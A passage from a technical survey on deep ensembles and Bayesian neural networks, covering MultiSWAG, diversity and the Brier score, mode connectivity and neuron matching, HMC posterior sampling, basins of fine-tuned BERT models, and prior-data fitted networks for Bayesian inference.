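Lakshminarayanan's group presented deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative to Bayesian methods. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argued that deep ensembles approximate Bayesian averaging well. They see the aim as approximating the average prediction, not the posterior itself. Two weight settings that produce the same function are redundant, even if both are highly probable, so a limited number of networks should cover different functions.

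One test used a small regression problem for which the Bayesian prediction could be calculated almost exactly. An ensemble of 50 networks came closer to that prediction than variational inference, which was far too confident in the gaps between groups of data points. Adding networks brought the ensemble's prediction closer to the Bayesian one, but drawing more samples from the variational distribution hardly helped.

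Wilson and Izmailov then combined the two approaches in MultiSWAG. They train K networks from different seeds, fit a SWAG Gaussian around each, and use the mixture

q(θ) = (1/K) Σₖ N(θ; μₖ, Σₖ)

where N is a Gaussian with centre μₖ and covariance matrix Σₖ. Training takes no longer than for a deep ensemble of K networks, but prediction costs more. The researchers drew 20 networks from each Gaussian, so five training runs produced 100 networks to average.

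On blurred CIFAR-10 images, MultiSWAG had a lower log loss than a deep ensemble with the same number of training runs. The advantage was large for severe blur, but for mild blur it appeared mainly with few training runs.

MultiSWA, a version of MultiSWAG that needs less compute, averages the predictions of only the networks at the centres of the Gaussians. It takes the same compute to run as a deep ensemble but performed better, so part of MultiSWAG's improvement comes from better centres and not from local diversity. MultiSWAG still did better than MultiSWA, which supports Fort's finding that local samples improve an ensemble.

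### A larger network instead of an ensemble

For the Brier score, the benefit of diversity has an exact value. On any input,

average score of the members − score of the ensemble = Σ꜀ Var(p꜀)

where Var(p꜀) is the variance of the members' probabilities for class c. Take the earlier example of two networks, one 90% sure of "cat" and the other 90% sure of "dog". If the picture shows a cat, they score 0.02 and 1.62, an average of 0.82. Their averaged prediction scores 0.50. The difference of 0.32 equals the variance, which is 0.16 for each class.

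An ensemble's Brier score therefore cannot be worse than its members' average. But this doesn't show that an ensemble is better than one larger network. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) examined that question in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*

One study compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 classifiers with a single, wider network that had nearly the same Brier score. For each test image, it calculated how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on one ResNet-18. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of similar photographs.

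Some correlation is unavoidable because both improvements are measured against the same ResNet-18 score. If that network did badly on an image, both alternatives have room to improve. The control comparisons are more informative. The improvements from the ensemble and the larger network were about as similar as those from two equally good ensembles or two equally good single networks.

They also tested whether ensembles are unusually accurate on unfamiliar images. A network's accuracy on ordinary images predicts its accuracy on many shifted datasets. Ensembles of four networks and ensembles that mixed different designs both followed the same trend as single networks. An ensemble was more accurate on shifted data than one of its members, but only by as much as its higher accuracy on ordinary data would predict.

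Abe's conclusion applies when a single network matches the ensemble's performance on ordinary images, and the researchers acknowledge that training such a network is not always straightforward. The conclusion therefore need not conflict with Ovadia's study, in which doubling the number of filters in a network did not improve its accuracy or calibration under medium or strong damage. The network with twice the filters may not have equaled a ten-member ensemble on ordinary images.

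For language models, *Pre-training under infinite compute* gives a reason to doubt that a larger network can always match an ensemble. Extrapolating from observed trends, it estimates that when training text is limited, an ensemble that averages separately trained models can reach a lower loss than a single model of any size. If this estimate holds, ensembles have a clear use in that setting.

### Diversity as a warning sign

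Researchers often treat disagreement within an ensemble as a sign that the networks lack knowledge about an input. One can split an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts:

U(average prediction) = Σ꜀ Var(p꜀) + average U of the members, where U(p) = 1 − Σ꜀ p꜀²

U is 0 for a completely confident prediction and grows as the probabilities spread out. In the cat and dog example, each network's uncertainty is 0.18, while the ensemble's is 0.50. The difference, 0.32, is the variance.

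Abe and colleagues measured the average uncertainty of individual networks and the variance between networks for 13 ensembles. Variance was higher on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, but it was nearly the same when they compared images with the same average uncertainty. Disagreement between networks therefore gave little extra help in detecting images from a new source.

In exact Bayesian calculations for a simpler model, they found that the variance remained higher on unfamiliar data even after this adjustment. They conclude that one should not treat the members of a deep ensemble as true samples from the posterior. This is compatible with Wilson and Izmailov's result, since a biased approximation can still be closer than the alternatives.

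Averaging can also make other warning methods less dependent on the seed. In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained five image classifiers whose ImageNet accuracy ranged only from 74.25% to 74.46%. They then tested detectors that use a classifier's outputs or internal features to recognise unfamiliar images, with each detector's threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images.

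In an extreme case, the detector RankFeat wrongly accepted between 46.6% and 84.7% of unfamiliar images across five seeds. For the simplest detector, which uses only the highest class probability, the range on one image collection was 55.7% to 61.0%. Averaging the networks' outputs or features before applying a detector improved detection and reduced the variation.

### Forcing networks to disagree

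The idea that an ensemble needs disagreement predates deep learning. *Popular Ensemble Methods* (2011) recounts a 1990 proof by Hansen and Salamon that if classifiers make independent errors and each has less than a 50% chance of being wrong about an input, the ensemble's expected error on that input falls to zero as the number of classifiers grows. Networks trained from different seeds share many errors, which is why the ImageNet ensemble's error levelled off at nearly 19%.

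An obvious remedy is to make the networks disagree more, which Lakshminarayanan's group and Fort's group both suggested as future work. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues tested this in nearly 600 ensembles in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023). They trained the members of each ensemble together and added a reward or penalty for diversity to the loss.

Rewarding diversity helped ensembles of small networks, such as an 8-layer ResNet, but harmed ensembles of larger ones, such as ResNet-18. Penalising diversity usually did not harm the larger ones and sometimes helped them. This fits Bhojanapalli's co-distillation results, in which penalising disagreement made individual networks more accurate.

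The researchers attribute this to large networks already being right and confident about most inputs. Suppose two networks both give the correct class a probability of 99%, for a log loss of 0.01. If a reward for diversity pushes one of them down to 60%, their average log loss rises by 0.25. Averaging the probabilities recovers only 0.03 of this, because the other network's probability can rise by at most one percentage point. Disagreement is useful only on inputs that some networks get wrong, but a general reward for diversity also changes the many good answers.

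Networks can also differ without such a reward, for example because they have different designs. Abe's group formed more than 1,000 ensembles from 304 separately trained networks. Mixing designs gave slightly better results than combining networks of one design, but using stronger members gave a much larger improvement, even though stronger networks disagreed less. With decision trees, however, the most diverse ensembles performed best.

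### Predicting the benefit from disagreement

Before paying for more training runs, an engineer might want to estimate how much an ensemble would help. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, related the benefit to normalised disagreement. They considered majority voting, in which the ensemble chooses the label that most members predict, and defined the relative improvement as

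I = (average error of the members − error of the vote) / average error of the members

Voting can do harm in unusual cases. Suppose that two of three classifiers are wrong on the same 10% of inputs and that all three are right on the rest. The average error is 6.7%, but the vote is wrong on 10%. To exclude such cases, Theisen's group assume a condition that they call competence. If W is the share of members that are wrong on an input, then for every t between 0 and ½,

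P(t ≤ W < ½) ≥ P(½ ≤ W ≤ 1 − t)

Roughly, errors by a minority must be at least as common as comparable errors by a majority. The condition held in all their tests, which included image classifiers and BERT models fine-tuned on seven language tasks. Under this condition, voting never does worse than the average member. If r is the average disagreement divided by the average error and there are C classes, then

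r ≥ I ≥ 2(C − 1)r/C − (3C − 4)/C

With two classes, the lower limit is r − 1, so an ensemble must help whenever disagreement exceeds the error rate. With ten classes, it is 1.8r − 2.6, which guarantees an improvement only if r is above 1.44. The CIFAR-10 classifiers in the retraining studies described earlier had an r of about 1, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that ensembling them would help.

The upper limit can also be far above the actual benefit. Bhojanapalli's ImageNet networks had r = 0.63, so voting could remove at most 63% of the errors. Averaging ten networks in Lakshminarayanan's ImageNet experiment removed only 16%. The two experiments used different networks, and averaging probabilities is not quite the same as voting, but the gap is large. The ratio is more useful for comparing ensembles, since Theisen and colleagues found a close linear relationship between r and the improvement.

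They also found that ensembles helped less when the individual models had enough capacity to fit every training example. Disagreement then often fell below the error rate. Decision trees were again an exception.

*OxEnsemble* (2025) applies these bounds to ensembles meant to work fairly for different groups of people when data sets are small. It considers errors on positive and negative cases within each group. Competence on the whole data set is not enough for fairness, because if most members make the same mistake on a small group, voting could raise that group's error while lowering the overall error.

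## Whether separate training runs reach separate solutions

Fort and colleagues argued that seed ensembles succeed because networks trained from different seeds compute different functions, and because a search confined to one low-loss region would miss most of this variety. The networks' disagreement on test images directly confirms the first claim, but later work has given several reasons to doubt the second, at least for image classifiers.

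### Low-loss paths between trained networks

Mixing the weights of two independently trained networks usually produces a network that performs badly. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, tested mixtures along the straight line between the weights of pairs of CIFAR-10 classifiers. The highest test error along the line was 90% for the older VGG-16 design, 80% for a ResNet and 66% for a wide ResNet. Guessing at random among the ten classes would also give a 90% error.

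A path with a single bend avoided these bad regions. For trained weights θ_A and θ_B and a bend at θ_M, the path is

θ(t) = (1 − 2t)θ_A + 2tθ_M for t from 0 to ½

θ(t) = (2 − 2t)θ_M + (2t − 1)θ_B for t from ½ to 1

The researchers kept the two ends fixed and trained only the bend, θ_M. At each step, they picked a random t, calculated the loss of the network at that point on the path, and adjusted θ_M to reduce it. Training loss and test error were nearly constant along the finished path.

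Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, found similar paths with a method from molecular physics. They placed a chain of networks on the straight line between two trained ones and moved each in the direction that lowered the loss, but only at right angles to the chain, so that the networks could not slide towards the ends. Where the loss between neighbours was still high, they added more networks. Training loss was almost constant along the finished paths, and test error rose slightly.

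The networks at the two ends did differ. For the ResNets and the similar DenseNets, the two networks had at most 70% of their misclassified images in common. If this means that they shared at most 70 of every 100 errors each made, then for every 100 errors per network, there were at least 60 images that only one of them classified correctly. That is a normalised disagreement of at least 0.6.

The networks at the two ends of the path make different predictions, so the predictions must change somewhere along it. Garipov's group measured how soon this happens by averaging the predictions of the network at one end with those of a network further along. For a ResNet on CIFAR-100, the average began to improve about a tenth of the way along. From t = 0.4 onwards, it was as accurate as averaging the predictions of the two ends. So the path contains many good networks whose predictions differ usefully,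 not just one function with its weights rescaled.

In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) extended these paths to multi-dimensional regions that connect many independently trained networks. They report that ensembles drawn from such regions outperformed seed ensembles in accuracy, calibration and robustness to shifted data. Finding such a region from a trained network took only a few more epochs.

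Trained networks are therefore not strictly isolated, but they can still lie in separate basins, because a basin's boundary depends on the loss along straight lines. Those boundaries may be real, or they may only result from the arbitrary order of the neurons.

### Matching the neurons of two networks

The usual measure of a boundary is the loss barrier, which is the highest loss on the straight line minus the average loss at its ends:

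barrier = max over λ of L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)]

where λ runs from 0 to 1. A barrier can appear even between two copies of the same function. The two-neuron network described at the start had weights (1, −1, 3, −1, 0, 2) in one order and (−1, 0, 2, 1, −1, 3) in the other. Their average is (0, −0.5, 2.5, 0, −0.5, 2.5). Both neurons of the averaged network compute ReLU(−0.5), which is 0, so its output is 0 for every input, although both original networks give 6 at x = 3. If one first puts the neurons in the same order, the two lists are identical and the barrier disappears.

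In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most barriers between networks trained by ordinary methods arise in this way. To test the idea, one has to find a good ordering among an astronomical number of possibilities. *Git Re-Basin* describes three methods:

- Activation matching runs the same inputs through both networks and records every neuron's output. In each layer, it then pairs the neurons one to one so that their outputs are as similar as possible. Fast algorithms solve this problem exactly.
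- Weight matching looks for the ordering of the second network's neurons that brings its weights closest to the first network's. Reordering one layer also rearranges the inputs of the next, so the layers cannot be solved separately, and an exact solution is out of reach for deeper networks. The researchers instead improve one layer at a time, with the others held fixed, until nothing changes.
- The third method searches for the ordering that gives the lowest loss halfway between the networks. It worked best but needs far more computation.

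Weight matching takes a few seconds to a few minutes and needs no data. The researchers used these methods to remove the barrier between two independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, and they believe they were the first to do so. On ImageNet, matching lowered the barrier but did not remove it. They suspect the barrier would be smaller for wider networks.

Matching also works poorly at the start of training, and connections appear only gradually. The researchers constructed solutions that no reordering could connect, though ordinary training did not produce them. The absence of barriers after matching therefore seems to depend on how a network is trained as well as on its design.

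*Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) considers linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between layers, with invertible weight matrices. Their zero-loss solutions fall into separate pieces that no path, even a curved one, can join without leaving zero loss. The sign of a determinant distinguishes the pieces, and swapping two neurons flips that sign, so reordering neurons can provably move a solution from one piece to another.

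Matching leaves both networks' predictions unchanged, because reordering changes neither function. Two classifiers that disagreed on 10.7% of test images before matching still disagree on 10.7% afterwards. But matching can show that networks with different functions fit into one basin. The straight line between them then passes through a series of good networks whose predictions gradually change from those of one network to those of the other.

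Most of the evidence also concerns pairs of networks. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that an ordering that connects network B to network A does not necessarily connect B to network C. In its experiments, barriers among three networks shrank as they became wider, which suggests that a single ordering might work for all of them under some conditions.

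In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) tested groups of five ResNets. They averaged the five networks' weights in random proportions and compared the resulting network's accuracy with the average of the five networks' accuracies, taken in the same proportions. The table shows the difference in percentage points. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Data set | No matching | Each network matched to the first | Each network matched to all the others |
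|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −71.7 | −25.8 | −14.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | −68.2 | −44.9 | −41.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | −53.8 | −46.3 | −44.5 |

Matching helped most on CIFAR-10, but the mixtures still lost almost 15 points there. The researchers found no ordering that put these five networks in the same basin, although better orderings might exist or wider networks might behave differently.

### Ensembles confined to one basin

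Reordering could not bring a whole seed ensemble into one basin, so Lion and colleagues trained new ensembles that stayed in one from the start. They relied on a 2020 finding by Frankle and colleagues that if a network is copied after a short period of training, the copies end up in the same basin even when each continues with a different data order. This fits the more recent finding by Kwok's group that the effect of small disturbances fades quickly after the start of training.

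They compared three ways to build a confined ensemble of five:

- Continued training: train one network, then keep training it at a constant, low learning rate and save it at regular intervals.
- Shared start: train one network for a while, then make five copies and finish training each with a different data order. On CIFAR-10, the copies separated after 10 of 110 epochs, and on CIFAR-100 after 40 of 190.
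- Shared start with imitation: do the same, but also train each copy to reproduce the predictions of a different member of an existing seed ensemble.

The first two methods used as much computation as the seed ensemble. The third also needs the seed ensemble, so it tests what one basin contains but is not a practical way to save training. The table gives test accuracy for the ResNets.

| Predictor | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Tiny ImageNet (%) |
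|---|---|---|---|
| Average single network | 93.0 | 73.4 | 55.4 |
| Continued training | 94.0 | 75.0 | 58.4 |
| Shared start | 94.2 | 75.9 | 59.8 |
| Shared start with imitation | 94.5 | 77.6 | 62.6 |
| Seed ensemble | 94.4 | 78.2 | 62.9 |

Without imitating networks from other basins, the shared-start ensembles recovered 82% of the seed ensemble's gain over a single network on CIFAR-10, but only 53% on CIFAR-100 and 60% on Tiny ImageNet. With imitation, they recovered the full gain on CIFAR-10, 87% on CIFAR-100 and 97% on Tiny ImageNet. Random mixtures of their weights lost at most 1.4 points on average, which shows that they remained in one basin.

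These percentages overstate how much diversity the researchers recovered, because imitation helped mostly by making the individual networks more accurate. On CIFAR-100, the imitating networks had a mean accuracy of 75.3%, almost two points above the members of the seed ensemble. Averaging their predictions added 2.2 points, compared with 4.7 for the seed ensemble and 2.4 for the shared-start ensemble without imitation.

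Lion's group anticipated this objection and trained seed ensembles with the same imitation loss. The individual members improved by a similar amount, but the ensembles barely improved, reaching 78.4% on CIFAR-100 and 63.3% on Tiny ImageNet. The researchers conclude that better individual training does not explain their result. This control also gives the fairest comparison, because the members of both kinds of ensemble are equally accurate. With imitation, confining an ensemble to one basin lowers its accuracy by 0.9 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 2.2 and 3.0 points without it.

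Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, lost more of the seed ensemble's gain. With imitation, they recovered between 76% and 79% of it.

An ensemble in one basin can be nearly as accurate as one spread over several, but Lion and colleagues achieved this only by copying networks from other basins. Networks that trained together for longer before separating were also less diverse. Ordinary training from different seeds is still a much easier way to find varied networks.

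This result is consistent with the measurements by Fort and colleagues, because a basin can contain much more variety than the area immediately around one solution. Fort and colleagues drew most of their local samples around a fully trained network, while Lion's networks separated early in training and then moved much further apart.

### Sampling the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Training finds only some of the good networks. To learn what the whole posterior looks like, one needs a method that samples it accurately, whatever the cost. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a form of MCMC that makes long moves through weight space. It treats the weights as the position of a particle that slides without friction over a surface, which is lower where the posterior probability is higher.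 Each sample takes three steps:

1. Give the particle a random velocity v.
2. Simulate its motion in many small steps, each of which uses the gradient over the entire training set.
3. Accept the end point as the next sample with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)), where H = −log p(θ | data) + ½‖v‖². Otherwise, count the old position again.

H is the particle's total energy. A perfect simulation would keep it constant, so the sampler would accept every move. The third step corrects for the errors that come from simulating motion in increments of finite size. Ordinary training has no such correction, and it uses small batches, whose noise would distort the samples.

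The researchers applied this to a 20-layer ResNet and 40,960 CIFAR-10 images, without data augmentation. They ran three chains, or separate runs of the sampler, on 512 specialised chips. Each sample took about 70,000 gradient calculations over the full training set. They discarded the first 50 samples of each chain and kept the next 240. All of this took as much computation as more than 60 million epochs of ordinary training.

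#### One long chain or several

If high barriers divided the posterior into isolated modes, each chain would stay in one mode and miss most of the variety. The researchers tested this with the statistic R̂, which compares the variance of all chains pooled together with the variance within each chain. R̂ is close to 1 when a single chain varies as much as the whole set. For predicted probabilities, it was below 1.1 in about 91% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB, a collection of film reviews for which they used a different network. With total computation held fixed, two or three chains were only slightly better than one.

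The chains mixed less well in weight space, where R̂ was very large for some weights. This could happen if the networks compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, but other differences could also cause it.

A single chain also produced varied predictions. On some CIFAR-10 images, the probability it assigned to the correct class moved back and forth between nearly 1 and nearly 0. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the posterior contains connected regions with very different functions, which HMC can explore. This goes further than the low-loss paths because the sampler had no preset endpoint. The shorter, approximate MCMC runs in Fort's study had produced less variety.

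One chain's average prediction gave a different label from the other two chains' average on 6.0% of test images, so the chains were not interchangeable. The researchers also acknowledge that no test can rule out that all three chains missed a large part of the posterior.

#### How close the cheaper methods come

The HMC samples are a reference for judging seed ensembles and other approximations. The table shows how far each method's predictions were from HMC's on CIFAR-10, and the method's average accuracy on corrupted test images. The first row compares one HMC chain with the other two. The two small-batch methods are MCMC approximations that add noise to ordinary training steps.

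| Method | Accuracy (%) | Disagreement with HMC (%) | Total variation from HMC | Accuracy on damaged images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 6.0 | 0.074 | 70.9 |
| Small-batch MCMC, cyclical learning rate | 89.6 | 7.3 | 0.099 | 76.4 |
| Small-batch MCMC, basic version | 89.3 | 8.5 | 0.110 | 78.8 |
| Seed ensemble of 50 | 88.5 | 8.5 | 0.115 | 77.0 |
| Variational inference | 86.5 | 11.3 | 0.136 | 75.4 |
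| Single network | 83.4 | 14.5 | 0.190 | 71.0 |

Seed ensembles came closer to HMC than variational inference did, which supports Wilson and Izmailov's argument that such ensembles approximate Bayesian averaging well. Part of the gap probably comes from the lower accuracy of variational inference. The small-batch methods matched HMC at least as well as the seed ensemble did. According to the paper's text, seed ensembles beat the basic version of these methods on total variation for ordinary images, but its figures show the reverse.

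Even so, the ensemble of 50 disagreed with HMC on more images than one HMC chain did with the others. Adding more networks might not close this gap, because ordinary training does not sample from the posterior.

#### Poor results on damaged images

HMC had the highest accuracy on ordinary images but the lowest on damaged ones, where it scored six points below the seed ensemble. On severely damaged images, even a single ordinary network did better. But HMC was slightly better than the ensemble at recognising images from other collections as unfamiliar. For example, when the unfamiliar images were house numbers, HMC gave the familiar image higher confidence than the unfamiliar one in 88% of random pairs, compared with 85% for the ensemble.

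Izmailov's group could improve HMC's robustness by making the posterior "colder", which means raising it to a power greater than 1 so that it concentrates on the most probable weights. They found this departure from the standard posterior unnecessary on ordinary images.

These results weaken the common explanation that seed ensembles did well on damaged images in Ovadia's study because they approximate the posterior. If that were the reason, a more accurate approximation should have done even better, but for this network and prior it did much worse. The robustness of seed ensembles must therefore depend on something that ordinary training provides and this posterior lacks.

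### Text classifiers in different basins

Most of the evidence that basins matter little comes from image classifiers. Neyshabur and colleagues (2020) found that those fine-tuned from the same pretrained network usually share a basin without any matching. However, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found that fine-tuned BERT models can end up in different basins linked to different rules.

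"Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies" used the 100 MNLI models that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned from one checkpoint. For each pair, the study measured the highest loss barrier on any stretch of the straight line between the models, then grouped models with low barriers between them. This produced a large cluster and a small one of 12 models. The study did the same with 100 models fine-tuned to recognise duplicate questions (QQP), and tested those on PAWS, a set of question pairs in which a changed word order can change the meaning.

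The table gives averages, with standard deviations in brackets. F1 combines the share of predicted duplicates that are correct with the share of real duplicates that the model finds.

| Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, accuracy (%) | 84.4 (0.2) | 83.9 (0.2) |
| HANS, pairs where shared words mislead, accuracy (%) | 30.1 (11.0) | 9.6 (3.3) |
| QQP, F1 (%) | 87.9 (0.1) | 87.2 (0.2) |
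| PAWS, F1 (%) | 43.6 (0.5) | 42.4 (0.4) |

Models in the smaller MNLI cluster relied more on shared words, regardless of sentence structure. But they tended to do better on HANS pairs that a model gets wrong if it treats a sentence as implying every clause in it. For example, "If the doctor left, the lawyer stayed" does not imply "The doctor left". A model that ignores sentence structure should be less prone to this mistake. Juneja and colleagues therefore argue that the clusters follow different rules and are not just better and worse versions of the same model.

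The clusters also differ on familiar text, by 2.5 standard deviations on MNLI and 7 on QQP. The QQP clusters differ more clearly on familiar questions than on PAWS, so the case that they use different rules is weaker for QQP. A model's basin also doesn't determine how much it relies on shared words. The clusters' sizes, averages and standard deviations imply that cluster membership explains only about 30% of the variance in the HANS score, and most of the rest is within the larger cluster.

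Neuron matching did not remove the boundary. When the researchers applied the methods from *Git Re-Basin* within each of BERT's attention heads, the best neuron order they found was the existing one. This makes sense because the models all started from the same pretrained weights, although a better order might exist.

Juneja's group compared the QQP models at three stages of fine-tuning to see whether they could still change basins. Models near the boundary sometimes drifted towards the larger cluster, but those near the centre of either cluster settled more firmly into that cluster. The rule a model will follow may therefore be predictable early in fine-tuning.

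Curved paths still connected the two MNLI clusters with almost constant loss on familiar text, but the models along these paths did badly on HANS. Connected models that are equally good on familiar text can thus behave very differently on a stress test, as one would expect from an underspecified training procedure.

The separate basins also depend on the training recipe. Models fine-tuned from RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but longer pretraining, did better on the misleading HANS pairs and formed no clear clusters, although the barriers between them were about as high as those between BERT models. The BERT clusters largely disappeared when the researchers trained the new classifier first and then fine-tuned the whole network.

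## Networks trained to output a Bayesian posterior

The Bayesian methods described so far treat a network's weights as uncertain and try to average over many settings of them. Engineers can also train a single network whose optimal output is a posterior probability. Only one function is then optimal, so we might expect runs with different seeds to learn the same one. Whether they do depends on how close each run gets to the optimum.

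### Learning from simulated data

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced prior-data fitted networks (PFNs). A PFN takes a whole data set and a new input, and outputs probabilities for the new input's label. To train one, the researchers need only a program that can draw data sets from the prior. They repeat four steps:

1. Draw a task at random from the prior, such as a function that links inputs to labels.
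2. Generate a small data set from it and hide some of the labels.
3. Give the network the visible data D and an input x whose label y is hidden.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the log loss, −log q(y | x, D), where q is the network's probability.

A coin example shows why this leads to a posterior. Suppose the prior treats every chance of heads between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The program picks a chance, simulates five tosses and hides the last one. Among simulated cases with three heads in the first four tosses, the fifth is heads two thirds of the time, which matches Bayes' rule. Predicting 67% in those cases therefore gives the lowest expected log loss, and the network can learn to do this without anyone calculating a posterior. TabPFN, a later network of this type, makes predictions for small tables of data in the same way.

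Neural posterior estimation applies a similar idea to scientific simulators. A simulator turns parameters into observations, but scientists usually want to infer the parameters from the observations. They draw parameters from a prior, simulate observations, and train a network to output a distribution that gives high probability to the parameters that produced them. In the earlier epidemic example, gradient descent found one of the many combinations of transmission rate and infectious period that fitted the data. An ideal posterior network would spread its probability over all of them, weighted by the prior.

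The network's output then represents uncertainty about the coin or the epidemic, but its weights are still a point estimate. Müller's group also trained PFNs to imitate Bayesian neural networks, using a prior that generated each task from a small random network. The PFN's output approximates an average over the plausible weights of that small network, but the PFN's own weights come from a single training run, and its output may not show whether that run stopped far from the optimum.

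### What a unique optimum guarantees

Müller and colleagues prove that the expected log loss has two parts:

expected loss = E[H(p)] + E[KL(p‖q)]

Here p is the exact posterior prediction for a given data set and new input, H is its entropy, and E averages over the simulated cases. The prior fixes the first part. The second is the excess loss, which is zero only if the network's output matches p. If the network can represent p, the optimal output is therefore unique for every input that has positive probability in training. The weights are not unique, because reordering the neurons changes the weights but not the outputs.

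Real training stops with some excess loss. The earlier limit on the distance between two language models applies here too, in a slightly stronger form. Suppose that two networks, q₁ and q₂, each have an excess loss of at most e nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). By Pinsker's inequality, on any input:

TV(p, q)² ≤ ½ KL(p‖q)

Averaging over inputs shows that each network's root-mean-square (RMS) total variation from p is at most √(e/2). The triangle inequality also holds for RMS distances, so:

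RMS TV(q₁, q₂) ≤ √(e/2) + √(e/2) = √(2e)

For e = 0.02, this again gives √0.04 = 0.2. The earlier limit covered only the average distance, which can't exceed the RMS distance.

Because the limit is proportional to the square root of the excess loss, lowering the limit from 0.2 to 0.01 requires reducing the excess loss by a factor of 400, to 0.00005 nats.

The inequality also gives a lower bound on excess loss when two networks disagree. If the RMS total variation between them is 0.2, at least one must have an excess loss of 0.02 or more. Comparing seeds can therefore reveal training error even when the exact posterior is intractable. Agreement is less informative, because both networks may have made the same error.

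### Differences that remain possible

Two networks can have the same loss and still differ by almost as much as the bound allows, because they can err in opposite directions. For example, if the correct probability of "yes" is 50% on every input, a network that always outputs 59.9% and one that always outputs 40.1% each have an excess loss of 0.02 nats, and the total variation distance between them is 0.198.

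The bound also applies only to an average over inputs. With the same excess loss of 0.02, both networks could be exactly right on 86% of inputs, while on the other 14%, where the correct answer is again 50%, one outputs 75% and the other 25%.

Errors on rare inputs can be larger still. If the prior includes only coins with a 40% to 60% chance of heads, twenty heads in a row occur in about one in 190,000 simulated data sets of twenty tosses. The exact posterior prediction for the next toss is 57% heads. A network that outputs 99% instead adds only about 0.000007 nats to its expected loss, so training does little to correct it. But a double-headed coin produces this input every time. The exact posterior would also predict badly for such a coin, because its prior excludes it, so a network can converge to the posterior and still be wrong.

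The loss does not restrict a network's output on inputs that never occur in training. If every simulated data set has at most 20 tosses, networks that give completely different answers after 100 tosses can all be optimal. These networks may still generalise in similar ways, but the uniqueness of the optimum is no reason to expect it.

### How close trained networks get

For some priors, researchers can calculate the exact posterior and measure the excess loss directly. Müller's group did this with Gaussian processes, a family of priors over functions for which the posterior prediction has a formula. In their examples, the PFN's averages and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. The match improved with more training and remained close for data sets of up to 2,000 examples.

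They then made the smoothness and scale of the functions uncertain too, which leaves no exact formula for the posterior. The lowest possible loss is unknown, but it is the same for every method, so a lower loss still means a smaller average KL divergence from the posterior. The PFN had a lower loss than both standard approximations, one of which, a form of MCMC, took at least 1,000 times as long as the PFN. The confidence intervals for these losses cover variation between sampled data sets, not between training runs, so they don't show how much a new seed would change the losses.

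Other work suggests that how closely networks match the optimal prediction depends on the problem. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated data with a known optimal prediction. The transformers could approximate this prediction in varied settings, but the approximation became harder when the inputs had more dimensions or the prior mixed more groups of tasks.

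*Universal priors* (2026) compared a transformer with an exact Bayesian estimator for priors that mixed 2, 5 or 10 possible data sources. The gap between the two was small compared with the exact estimator's regret, which is its extra error from not knowing the true source. However, the researchers deliberately chose cases where this regret was much larger than the gap, so the comparison provides little evidence about the gap's absolute size.

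*Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?* (Reuter, Rudner and colleagues, 2025) tested transformers that output samples from a posterior over a statistical model's hidden quantities. On real data sets, the samples were similar in quality to those from MCMC or variational inference. MCMC and variational inference are usually approximations too, so similar quality does not establish that the excess loss is small.

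#### Overconfident posteriors in science

In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) tested neural posterior estimation and several related algorithms used in simulation-based science, and found that all of them could produce overconfident posteriors.

A standard check for overconfidence is coverage, the share of simulated cases in which an interval contains the true parameter. If the exact posterior is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a network outputs one with the same centre but a standard deviation of 0.5, the network's 95% intervals contain the true value only 67% of the time. Averaged over the prior, intervals from the exact posterior have the stated coverage, so a network with lower coverage cannot have reached the optimum.

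*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026), which revisits the study, accepts that posterior approximations will never be perfect and argues that researchers should above all avoid overconfidence. Science often advances by ruling out hypotheses, and a posterior that is too narrow can rule out the true parameter value, while one that is too wide only fails to rule out some false ones. Log loss also penalizes the narrow posterior more in the example above, where the excess loss is 0.81 nats for a standard deviation of 0.5 and 0.32 nats for one of 2.

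Hermans and colleagues found that averaging several posterior approximations gave a more reliable and less overconfident result. One reason is that the average of several distributions with different centres is wider than a typical member. But averaging doesn't help if all the members are too narrow around the same wrong value.

#### What an ensemble's gain reveals

The gain from averaging also gives a minimum for the members' training error. An ensemble's expected loss can't be below the lowest possible loss, so

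average excess loss of members ≥ average loss of members − loss of ensemble

If an ensemble does better than its members' average, at least one member was not at the optimum. In the earlier example, averaging outputs of 59.9% and 40.1% gives the correct 50%, and the gain of 0.02 nats equals each network's excess loss. If both networks output 59.9%, the gain is zero even though both are wrong.

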